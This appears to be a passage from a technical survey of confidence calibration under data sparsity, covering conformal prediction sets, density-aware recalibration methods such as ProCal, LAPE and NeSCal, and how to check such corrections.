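Low accuracy limits what abstention can achieve. If a model is right on a share $p$ of all cases and answers only a share $c$ of them, its accuracy on the answered cases is at most $p/c$. In Jiang and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-VL-32B was right on 4.3% of ultra-rare cases. If it answers only the 10% it is most confident about, at most 43% of those answers can be right, even if its confidence ranks the cases perfectly. Recalibration can't raise this limit because it doesn't produce more correct answers.

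The same model also shows that confidence can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. Its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90 but was far too high on average. Llama-3.1-8B gave the same top confidence so often that the most confident group contained 92% of the cases, which meant a threshold could hardly narrow the selection.

Models differ in how often they abstain, for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Abdallah and colleagues made "None of the above" the correct option in one version of their test. On the MuSiQue questions, Qwen2.5-7B chose it 3.2% of the time and DeepSeek-V2-Lite 68.6%, although DeepSeek-V2-Lite was less accurate on the ordinary version.

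In the recommendation study, the models' confidence hardly changed with the subject. Ravikumar collected nearly 3,000 recommendations for each of the 12 combinations of model and catalogue. Average confidence for each combination was between 67 and 86 out of 100, while the share of recommended items that existed ranged from 39% to 99%. All four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large, were underconfident on films and overconfident by 24 to 43 points on toys. Discarding low-confidence recommendations changed the share of nonexistent items by at most 1.65 points.

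*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey, describes research from 2026 and earlier in which errors increase as subjects become less popular but confidence doesn't fall to match. If confidence is nearly constant, the signed gap between confidence and accuracy depends almost entirely on accuracy. Anything that predicts accuracy will then also predict the gap, which makes it hard to attribute the gap to popularity in particular.

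The same pattern would appear if unpopular subjects were harder. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) found that 11 language models were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on the easiest ones. One can separate the two explanations by keeping the form of the question fixed, for instance by asking only for birthplaces, and varying the popularity of the person.

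### Intervals for numerical predictions

A model that predicts a number can express its uncertainty as an interval. The share of intervals that contain the true value is called the coverage, and 90% intervals are calibrated if their coverage is 90%. The signed gap is the stated level minus the coverage, so a positive gap means overconfidence, as it does for classifiers.

Coverage errors in dense and sparse regions can cancel here too. Suppose a model's prediction errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 in the dense half of the data and 2 in the sparse half. If the model gives every prediction an interval of ±2.61, the intervals contain the true value about 99% of the time in the dense half and 81% in the sparse half. Average coverage is then 90%, so the intervals meet a 90% target overall despite being too wide in the dense half and too narrow in the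 sparse half.

| Part of the test set | Standard deviation of errors | Coverage | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense half | 1 | 0.99 | −0.09 |
| Sparse half | 2 | 0.81 | +0.09 |
| All | | 0.90 | 0.00 |

With 500 inputs in a stratum, the standard error of a coverage near 90% is about 1.3 percentage points, so a gap several times that size would be easy to detect. The table should also include the average interval width, because a model can reach any coverage by making its intervals wide enough. Counting misses above and below the interval separately is also useful, because a model whose predictions are all too low can still have 90% coverage.

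For numerical predictions, interval width serves the same role as a classifier's confidence. To test whether density is related to coverage beyond what width already reflects, one can compare dense and sparse inputs with intervals of similar width.

### Estimating errors from neighbours

GeoQ, the method of Nguyen and colleagues for networks that imitate physical simulations, estimates the size of the error at each new input. It starts from a simple bound. If neither the true function nor the network can change by more than $L_F$ and $L_{\hat F}$ per unit of distance, then the errors $E$ at two inputs $x$ and $x_0$ satisfy

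$$E(x) \le E(x_0) + (L_F + L_{\hat F})\,\text{dist}(x, x_0)$$

This follows from the triangle inequality, but the bound is usually too loose to be useful. If the error at a known point is 0.1, both limits are 2 and the distance is 0.5, the bound is 2.1. GeoQ keeps the form of the bound and learns the second term from data:

$$\hat E(x) = \text{average error of the nearest known points} + g(\text{position and distance relative to known data})$$

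The function $g$ estimates a high quantile of how far the error at an input exceeds the average error of its neighbours. To get training examples for $g$, Nguyen and colleagues divide the data into regions, leave out one region at a time, train a temporary network on the rest, and measure its errors on the region left out. This produces examples of predictions far from the training data as well as close to it.

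Because $g$ estimates a quantile, one can check GeoQ separately in sparse and dense regions, just as one would check a prediction interval. If $g$ is set to the 90% quantile, the true error should stay below the estimate at least 90% of the time in both regions. The estimates will tend to be too high for inputs that are easier than their neighbours, since $g$ is never negative.

GeoQ also computes a support score from neighbour distance, but it measures distance between the features that $g$ uses, not between the inputs. An input far from all known data can therefore count as supported if the training examples for $g$ included predictions made at a similar distance. The score indicates the reliability of the error estimate, not of the prediction. Nguyen and colleagues also assume that new inputs come from the same simulator or other data source as the known ones.

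Chemists have long used a simpler version of this idea. When a model predicts a property such as toxicity, they check whether the new molecule is similar enough to those in the training data to fall within the model's "applicability domain". A common measure of similarity is the number of structural features that two molecules share, divided by the number found in either. If one molecule has 40 features, another has 50 and they share 30, the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. A single cut-off only separates molecules inside the domain from those outside it. Reporting interval coverage for several bands of similarity would show how quickly reliability falls as similarity decreases. Similarity is an imperfect guide, though, because a small change in structure can sometimes change a molecule's behaviour a great deal.

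### A local measure without strata

Walker, Klaus and colleagues, in *Local Modified Cramér–von Mises Distance for Uncertainty Calibration Assessment in Regression*, avoid dividing the inputs into groups, because different ways of grouping can lead to different verdicts on the same model. They compare the observed outcomes around a chosen point $m$ with the distributions that the model predicted there. With $N$ test inputs $x_n$ and outcomes $y_n$, their measure is

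$$D(m) = \iint w(b_x)\,w(b_y)\int\Bigl[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} K(x_n,m,b_x)\,\bigl(F_n(u,b_y) - K(y_n,u,b_y)\bigr)\Bigr]^2 du\,db_x\,db_y$$

The kernel $K$ has width $b_x$ for inputs and $b_y$ for outcomes, and the functions $w$ weight the different widths. $F_n(u,b_y)$ is the predicted distribution for input $n$, smoothed around the value $u$. The term in round brackets is therefore the difference between prediction and outcome, and inputs close to $m$ get the most weight. Integrating over many kernel widths avoids having to choose a single one, but the user must still choose the largest width.

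The measure is poorly suited to comparing sparse and dense regions because it divides by the size of the whole test set, not by the number of inputs near $m$. If a sparse region has a tenth as many inputs as a dense one and the same systematic error, the sum in square brackets is a tenth as large, and $D$ is a hundredth as large. A low value in a sparse region may therefore only mean that there is little data there. Dividing the sum by the total kernel weight around $m$ would correct this but also make the estimate noisier where data are scarce.

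Walker and colleagues address a related problem at the edges of the data, where the measure collapses towards zero. They multiply it by a penalty that grows when the inputs near $m$ lie mostly to one side. At a moderate strength of 5, a squared offset of 0.5, if above the threshold for applying the penalty, multiplies the measure by about 520. A high value near an edge is then more a warning about missing data than a measurement of calibration. The penalty also misses sparse regions where the data are spread evenly on all sides.

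The measure's computing time grows with the square of the number of test inputs. Walker and colleagues tested it on synthetic data, where it revealed local miscalibration in Bayesian neural networks, which predict a distribution instead of a single number. Its usefulness for real data with many input dimensions is still unclear.

### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction uses a held-out calibration set to turn a classifier's probabilities into a set of candidate labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. In one standard method, Adaptive Prediction Sets (APS), an example's score is the total probability of the classes from the most probable down to the correct one. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the second class is correct, the score is 0.9.

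With 999 calibration examples and a target of 95%, the threshold is the 950th smallest score. For a new input, the set contains every class whose score is at or below the threshold. If the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks among them. The chance that it is no larger than the 950th smallest is therefore at least 95%, however poor the classifier is.

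This guarantee is an average over all inputs. If coverage is 97% on the 90% of inputs that are typical, it can be as low as 77% on the other 10% and still average 95%. If the classifier is overconfident on atypical inputs, coverage should fall short there, because the top few classes use up nearly all the probability before the prediction set reaches the correct class.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found this pattern with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They tested APS and a variant called RAPS, which adds a penalty to keep the sets small. Both reached 95% coverage overall but fell short on images with high atypicality or low confidence. For ResNet-18, the shortfall on atypical images remained when they averaged over all confidence levels.

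They then divided the images into six groups by confidence and six by atypicality, and set a separate threshold for each of the 36 combinations. Coverage improved in the groups where it had been too low. The average set size fell from 21.3 to 15.6 labels for APS but rose from 4.2 to 9.1 for RAPS. The single threshold in RAPS had made sets too small for low-confidence images, so correcting the coverage enlarged those sets, while sets for high-confidence images became smaller. Judged only by average set size, the correction would therefore have seemed to make RAPS worse.

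These results don't show how much of the improvement came from atypicality, because the groups also depend on confidence. Comparing the 36 thresholds with six thresholds based on confidence alone would separate their effects.

Separate thresholds also need enough calibration examples in every group. If 25,000 images were split into 36 equal groups, each would have about 700, and coverage in each group would typically be within one percentage point of the target. The groups are unlikely to be equal in size, though, because atypical images tend to have low confidence. In a group of 50 examples, coverage would typically be off by about 3 points, and in a group of fewer than 19, no threshold can guarantee 95% coverage without including every label.

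A separate threshold does not help with a kind of input that is missing from the calibration set. In a study of rare diseases, Jiang and colleagues found that conformal calibration missed its target error rate on diseases that did not appear in the calibration data.

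## Correcting confidence by density and checking the correction

Setting separate prediction-set thresholds for typical and atypical images is a correction based on density. One can also correct a classifier's confidence by density, lowering it in sparse regions if the model is overconfident on held-out data there. Some methods use only the distances to an input's neighbours, while others also use the neighbours' labels or predictions.

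### ProCal

Xiong and colleagues' correction, ProCal, takes the confidence and proximity of an input and returns a new confidence for the model's top answer, so the answer never changes. The starting confidence can come from the model or from another recalibration method. ProCal has two forms.

The first, density-ratio calibration, suits confidences that can take any value. One splits the held-out examples into those the model got right and those it got wrong. In each group one estimates how densely the examples lie around every combination of confidence $c$ and proximity $D$, by placing a small Gaussian bump on each example and adding up the bumps. With $f_R$ and $f_W$ for the two densities and $n_R$ and $n_W$ for the numbers of right and wrong answers, Bayes' rule gives the new confidence:

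$$P(\text{right} \mid c, D) = \frac{f_R(c,D)}{f_R(c,D) + \gamma\, f_W(c,D)}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{n_W}{n_R}$$

Suppose the model got 800 of 1,000 held-out inputs right, so $\gamma$ is 0.25. At a confidence of 0.9 and low proximity, $f_R$ is 0.5 and $f_W$ is 1.0, so the new confidence is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.67. At the same confidence and high proximity, $f_R$ is 3.0 and $f_W$ is 0.6, so the new confidence is 3.0 / (3.0 + 0.15) = 0.95.

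The second form, bin mean-shift, is meant for recalibration methods that return only a few distinct values, for which smooth densities are a poor fit. One divides the held-out data into cells by confidence and proximity, measures the signed gap in each cell, and subtracts half of it from every confidence in the cell. Take a cell of 160 inputs with a mean confidence of 0.85, of which the model got 120 right. Accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is +0.10, so every confidence in the cell falls by 0.05. An input at 0.87 moves to 0.82 and one at 0.83 moves to 0.78. (Upward shifts need a cap, since they could push a confidence above 1.)

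Xiong and colleagues subtract only half because the measured gap is partly noise. If a cell has a true gap $e$ and the measured gap has standard error $\sigma$, subtracting a share $\lambda$ of the measured gap leaves an average squared error of

$$(1-\lambda)^2 e^2 + \lambda^2\sigma^2$$

This is smallest at $\lambda = e^2/(e^2+\sigma^2)$, so half is the ideal share when the true gap equals the standard error. In the example, the standard error is 0.034. Subtracting the whole gap would be better than subtracting half if the true gap were above 0.059, and leaving the cell alone would be better if it were below 0.020. Choosing the share separately for each cell would be a natural refinement, but Xiong and colleagues use one half everywhere.

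They also prove that in two-class problems with enough data, subtracting the whole gap lowers the Brier score by the average squared gap of the cells. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. The experiments subtract only half the gap, which the theorem doesn't cover, but the same algebra shows that this achieves three quarters of the reduction, or 0.0075 out of 0.0100 in the example cell.

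### How much of ProCal's improvement comes from density

On iNaturalist 2021, ProCal lowered ECE from 4.85 to 0.78 percentage points. The table lists this with some of Xiong and colleagues' other results, all in percentage points. ECE here uses equal-width bins. The rows that start from raw confidence or temperature scaling use the density-ratio form, and the rest use the shift form.

| Model and test data | Starting point | ECE | ECE with ProCal | PIECE | PIECE with ProCal |
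|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, iNaturalist | Raw confidence | 4.85 | 0.78 | 4.91 | 1.51 |
| ResNet-50, iNaturalist | Multi-isotonic regression | 1.05 | 0.98 | 1.63 | 1.64 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Raw confidence | 8.72 | 2.78 | 8.91 | 3.42 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Multi-isotonic regression | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.98 | 1.88 |
| MLP Mixer, ImageNet | Multi-isotonic regression | 1.11 | 0.93 | 3.39 | 2.21 |
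| ViT, ImageNet | Histogram binning | 4.69 | 6.88 | 7.32 | 7.76 |
| RoBERTa, Yahoo Answers | Temperature scaling | 0.50 | 0.42 | 2.22 | 1.34 |
| ViT-Large, ImageNet-Sketch | Temperature scaling | 7.60 | 2.38 | 7.95 | 3.27 |
| ViT-Large, ImageNet-Sketch | Multi-isotonic regression | 0.28 | 1.22 | 4.24 | 2.73 |

Most of the improvement on iNaturalist doesn't depend on using density. Multi-isotonic regression, which ignores proximity, reaches an ECE of 1.05 and a PIECE of 1.63, and with 50,000 test images sampling noise alone could produce a PIECE of up to 2.2. The density-ratio form re-estimates accuracy at every confidence, so it also removes errors that are the same at all densities. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the isotonic curve alone had a lower ECE and PIECE than the density ratio applied to raw confidence.

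Correcting confidence by density helps where errors at different densities had been cancelling out. ProCal lowered PIECE by more than a point but barely changed ECE, both for MLP Mixer after isotonic regression and for RoBERTa after temperature scaling. Across the 504 ImageNet models, it also brought the bias index much closer to zero, which removing an error shared by all densities could not do.

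Every rise in ECE in the published tables occurred with the shift form. Some of these rises are probably noise added by the correction. When the starting confidences are already close to calibrated, most of a cell's measured gap is chance, and the correction shifts the confidences by half of that gap. The rise on ImageNet-Sketch from 0.28 to 1.22 is different, because PIECE fell by 1.5 points at the same time. The errors became smaller but cancelled less completely. This doesn't explain the rise for ViT after histogram binning, where PIECE rose too.

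### Letting the temperature depend on density

With 150 cells, ProCal's shift form has 150 numbers to estimate. Yuksekgonul and colleagues instead assume that the right adjustment varies smoothly with atypicality. Their atypicality-aware recalibration changes the probability $\hat P(y \mid x)$ of every class $y$:

$$\log \hat P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \varphi(a)\,\log \hat P(y \mid x) + S_y + \text{constant}, \qquad \varphi(a) = c_2a^2 + c_1a + c_0$$

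Here $a$ is the atypicality of the input, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor $\varphi$ is one divided by a temperature, so a smaller $\varphi$ means less confidence. $S_y$ is a fixed bonus or penalty for class $y$. For 1,000 classes the method has 1,003 parameters. One fits them on held-out data by minimising the log loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class.

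Suppose a model gives a common class a probability of 0.9 and a rare class 0.1, which is odds of 9 to 1. If $\varphi$ is 0.5 for an atypical input, the odds become the square root of 9, or 3 to 1, and the confidence drops to 0.75. If the rare class also has a bonus of 1.5, the odds are multiplied by $e^{-1.5}$, or 0.22. They fall to 0.67 to 1, so the model predicts the rare class instead. For a typical input with $\varphi = 1$, the same bonus leaves odds of 2 to 1, so the model still predicts the common class.

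The class terms let this method change accuracy, which temperature scaling and ProCal can't do, but they may have little to do with atypicality. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that rare classes needed larger positive terms, and their held-out sets contain equal numbers of every class, unlike the training sets. The textbook adjustment for moving to a balanced class mix sets each class's term to minus the logarithm of its training frequency, which favors rare classes. Favoring them would harm a user whose inputs have the same class mix as the training data.

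The formula can give unreasonable values of $\varphi$ outside the range of the held-out data. With $\varphi(a) = 1.1 - 0.2a - 0.3a^2$, the factor falls from 1.1 at $a=0$ to 0.6 at $a=1$. If a new input has an atypicality of 2, the factor is −0.5, which reverses the order of the classes. Capping atypicality at the highest value in the held-out data is a simple precaution.

Three coefficients seem to be enough within the range of the data. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that their method calibrated models trained on balanced classes about as well as adaptive temperature scaling, whose temperature function has millions of parameters.

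Density-aware calibration, introduced by Tomani and colleagues in 2023, also gives each input its own temperature. According to Horowitz and Gal, it derives that temperature from density measures in the network's hidden layers. The temperature can, for example, be a constant plus a weighted sum of neighbour distances in several layers. With a constant of 0.8 and weights of 0.1 and 0.3 on two layers, an input with distances of 0.5 in both gets a temperature of 1.0, while one with distances of 1 and 2 gets 1.5. Using several layers gives some protection against feature collapse in the last one. Like ordinary temperature scaling, the method leaves accuracy unchanged.

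### Using the neighbours' labels

A correction that uses only density must treat two equally dense regions alike, even when the model is overconfident in one and underconfident in the other, as in the six-region example. Checking the neighbours' correct labels can distinguish the two regions.

*Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* does this with LoCal Nets, small networks trained on held-out data after the main network is finished. One part compresses the network's features into fewer dimensions, and the other computes new class scores. In the new feature space, let $\hat\theta_i$ be the label frequencies among the neighbours of input $x_i$, with closer neighbours counting more. Training minimises

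$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Bigl[\, d_{JS}(\hat p_i, \hat\theta_i) + \lambda\,\ell(y_i, \hat\theta_i) \Bigr]$$

The first term is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the new prediction $\hat p_i$ and the local frequencies, which measures how much the two probability distributions differ. The second term is the log loss of the local frequencies. It pulls inputs with the same label together, and each class can collapse into a single clump if the term's weight $\lambda$ is too large or the neighbourhood is too wide. After training, predictions no longer require a search for neighbours.

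The paper compares log loss on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TissueMNIST for several methods, including Dirichlet calibration, which adjusts all the class probabilities jointly.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TissueMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.494 | 1.502 | 2.100 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.362 | 1.277 | 1.112 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.332 | 1.154 | 1.052 |
| LoCal Nets | 0.347 | 1.125 | 1.012 |

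LoCal Nets also had the lowest local calibration error on all three datasets, but this measure is close to the one they are trained to minimise. Dirichlet calibration, which does not use location, had a lower ECE than LoCal Nets on CIFAR-10 and TissueMNIST.

Accuracy also rose, by 2.7 points on TissueMNIST. Barbera and colleagues attribute this to the new features, but the extra labelled data could also explain it. On the two CIFAR datasets, the main network trained on 22,500 images, and the recalibration methods then had another 9,000 labelled images to learn from. A main network retrained with those images included would be a fairer baseline for anyone deciding how to use the labels.

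LAPE, the method of Wang and colleagues, keeps the existing features and makes a smaller change. It starts from the output of any ordinary recalibration method, which it calls the anchor. For a new input it finds the $m$ nearest held-out examples and computes the frequency of each class among them, with slight smoothing so that no class gets zero. It then mixes the two:

$$\hat p(k) = (1-\alpha)\,\text{anchor}(k) + \alpha\,\frac{\text{neighbours in class } k + 1/K}{m+1}$$

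where $K$ is the number of classes. Suppose there are three classes, the anchor gives the top class 0.80, and 12 of 20 neighbours belong to it. The local frequency is 12.33/21 = 0.59, and with $\alpha = 0.3$ the result is 0.74. LAPE chooses $m$ and $\alpha$ separately for every new input, by testing which values would best have predicted each neighbour's label from the labels of the others.

Wang and colleagues' 100-dimensional simulation, described earlier, shows why they mix the two sources instead of using the neighbours alone. The true class probabilities were known, so they could compute the average error of each estimate directly.

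| Test inputs | Model's probability | Label frequency of 50 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Near the class boundary (true probability 0.35 to 0.65) | 0.107 | 0.097 |
| All | 0.094 | 0.106 |

Local frequencies had lower error than the model's own estimates near the boundary, but higher error overall. The advantage near the boundary is small, about the size of the reported spread in the model's error. Sampling noise limits how accurate local frequencies can be. Even if all 50 neighbours had the same true probability as the input, 0.5, their label frequency would differ from it by about 0.056 on average.

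An input can be near a class boundary without being in a sparse region. Wang and colleagues warn that relying on neighbours in a sparse region can add variance, so LAPE has to fall back on its anchor there. Neighbours' labels are therefore most useful in dense regions where the model makes errors. A density correction pools all the sparse inputs, so it can at least fix the error they share. In experiments on tabular data and images, adding LAPE to four existing methods often lowered log loss and ECE, though not for every combination.

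### Smoothing predictions during training

Horowitz and Gal's method, NeSCal, is applied earlier, while the network is still training. It links each training example to its ten nearest neighbours in feature space and adds a penalty when the predictions for linked examples differ. The penalty doesn't use labels, so it doesn't depend on which of two differing predictions is better.

They work out when such smoothing helps. Let two neighbours have true probabilities $a_1$ and $a_2$ of being answered correctly, and let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be their confidences minus those probabilities. Replacing both confidences by their average leaves the sum of the two errors unchanged, but the difference between the errors changes in size from $|e_1-e_2|$ to $|a_1-a_2|$. The total squared error is half of the squared sum plus half of the squared difference, so averaging over repeated training runs helps exactly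 when

$$(a_1-a_2)^2 < \mathbb{E}\bigl[(e_1-e_2)^2\bigr]$$

If two neighbouring points have true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 and confidences of 0.95 and 0.65, the errors are +0.15 and −0.05. Smoothing both confidences to their average, 0.80, cuts the total squared error from 0.025 to 0.010. If the confidences are 0.95 and 0.85, both errors are +0.15, and smoothing both to 0.90 raises the total from 0.045 to 0.050. Smoothing therefore doesn't correct overconfidence that neighbours share, which we would expect to see if a whole sparse region is overconfident.

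The experiments fit this account. NeSCal had lower log loss than ordinary training in all eleven settings, and after temperature scaling it had the lowest log loss of eight training methods in seven of the eight image and tabular settings. Its ECE before temperature scaling was less impressive. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, ECE with equal-count bins was 2.2 points, compared with 0.8 for the best alternative. Linking random examples instead of neighbours gave a higher log loss in all three tests, so the geometry of the feature space matters.

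Horowitz and Gal also combined each training method with five recalibration methods: temperature scaling, Dirichlet calibration, density-aware calibration, LoCal Nets and the local recalibration method of Luo and colleagues. When each training method was paired with the recalibration method that suited it best, NeSCal had the lowest log loss in six of the eight image and tabular settings. This result compares training methods, so it doesn't show whether density-aware or local recalibration is worth choosing over temperature scaling.

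### Checking a correction

A correction needs to be tested on data not used to fit it. If ProCal subtracts half the gap in every cell, PIECE computed on the same data and cells falls by exactly half, even if all the gaps are due to chance. Subtracting the whole gap would bring PIECE almost to zero. But for a perfectly calibrated model with an accuracy of 0.9, subtracting the whole gap would introduce an average error of about 1.9 points on new data, assuming the gaps were estimated from 167 held-out inputs per cell.

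The same problem arises when one correction is applied after another. If a temperature and the cell shifts are fitted on the same examples, the errors left after the first correction look smaller than they are. Splitting the data in two avoids this but leaves fewer labels for fitting each correction. Wang and colleagues use cross-fitting instead. They divide the held-out data into several parts, fit the first correction on all but one part, apply it to the part left out, and repeat until every example has a prediction that didn't use its own label. They then fit the second correction to those predictions. The final test set must stay separate from all of this, as must any data used to choose settings such as the number of neighbours.

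ECE should not be the only measure. Log loss and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, so reporting the true probability gives the best average score. In the two-group example, where every confidence was 0.7, a perfect density correction would set the confidences to 0.5 in the sparse half and 0.9 in the dense half.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.17 |
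| Log loss | 0.61 | 0.51 |

The correction's benefit does not show up in ECE at all. Horowitz and Gal also found that strong smoothing can lower ECE while making accuracy and log loss worse, so they chose their settings by log loss. For a method like ProCal, which changes only the confidence in the top answer, one computes these scores on whether that answer was right.

Proper scores measure calibration together with everything else that makes predictions good, so differences in score look small. Computing the difference input by input on the same test set helps. Suppose a group with an accuracy of 0.8 is overconfident by 0.05 and a correction removes the whole gap. The group's Brier score improves by only 0.0025, and detecting this improvement with 80% probability takes about 2,000 inputs from the group, four times as many as detecting the original gap.

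The signed gap between confidence and accuracy in each stratum shows where the correction changed calibration. A useful correction brings the sparse gap towards zero without pushing the dense gap away from it. The strata should be defined with a different density score from the one the correction used, or at least with different cut-offs. Splitting the strata by predicted class as well can reveal opposite errors that the correction left behind because density was a proxy for class frequency.

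Showing that density caused the improvement requires a control that ignores density. For ProCal's density ratio, the control could be the same kernel estimate computed from confidence alone. For atypicality-aware recalibration, it would be one temperature plus the same class terms. If the control scores as well on new data, it is the better choice because it is simpler.

The last check is to test the correction on data from a different source, because a correction fitted on one kind of input may be wrong for another. The temperature fitted on ImageNet photographs, for example, was wrong for sketches. ProCal, fitted on the same photographs, reduced PIECE on the sketches whatever method it started from. The remaining values, between 2.6 and 3.3, still exceed the 2.2 that noise could explain. One reason to expect some remaining error is that proximity hardly distinguishes very distant inputs.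 Distances of 6 and 12 correspond to proximities of 0.0025 and 0.000006, so both get the correction learned from the sparsest photographs.

On corrupted images, NeSCal had lower log loss and ECE than ordinary training in four of five settings. Wang and colleagues found LAPE most useful under shift when the held-out data included examples from the new source. Both results are encouraging, but the methods still need to be tested on the kind of shift a user expects.

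### When another remedy is better

When confidence is used to decide which predictions to defer for review, correcting it matters only if the new value falls on the other side of the deferral threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, lowering the confidence of sparse inputs from 0.97 to 0.90 changes no decision, however much it improves calibration. It is therefore worth comparing the average loss with and without a correction before adopting it, using the actual costs of errors and reviews.

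Sometimes a sparse region has too few labels to correct the model's confidence there. With 30 labelled inputs and an accuracy near 0.8, the 95% interval for that accuracy is about ±0.14, and narrowing it to ±0.05 takes about 250 labelled inputs. Until those are available, sending every input beyond a certain neighbour distance to a person is safer than trusting an adjusted confidence, and that distance can be set without labels. It is also safer to send a person any input that may belong to a class the model has never seen.

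Labels for the sparse region are often the best thing to buy, because they can be used either to measure the error or to retrain the model. Suppose a service receives 1,000 sparse inputs a month, the model is right on 60% of them, and no score separates the right answers from the wrong ones. If an error costs 1 and a review costs 0.4, accepting every answer costs 400 a month and so does reviewing every answer, so even perfect calibration saves nothing. Labelling 2,000 of these inputs at 0.4 each costs 800. If retraining on them raises accuracy to 80%, the monthly loss falls to 200, and the savings cover the cost of the labels in four months.
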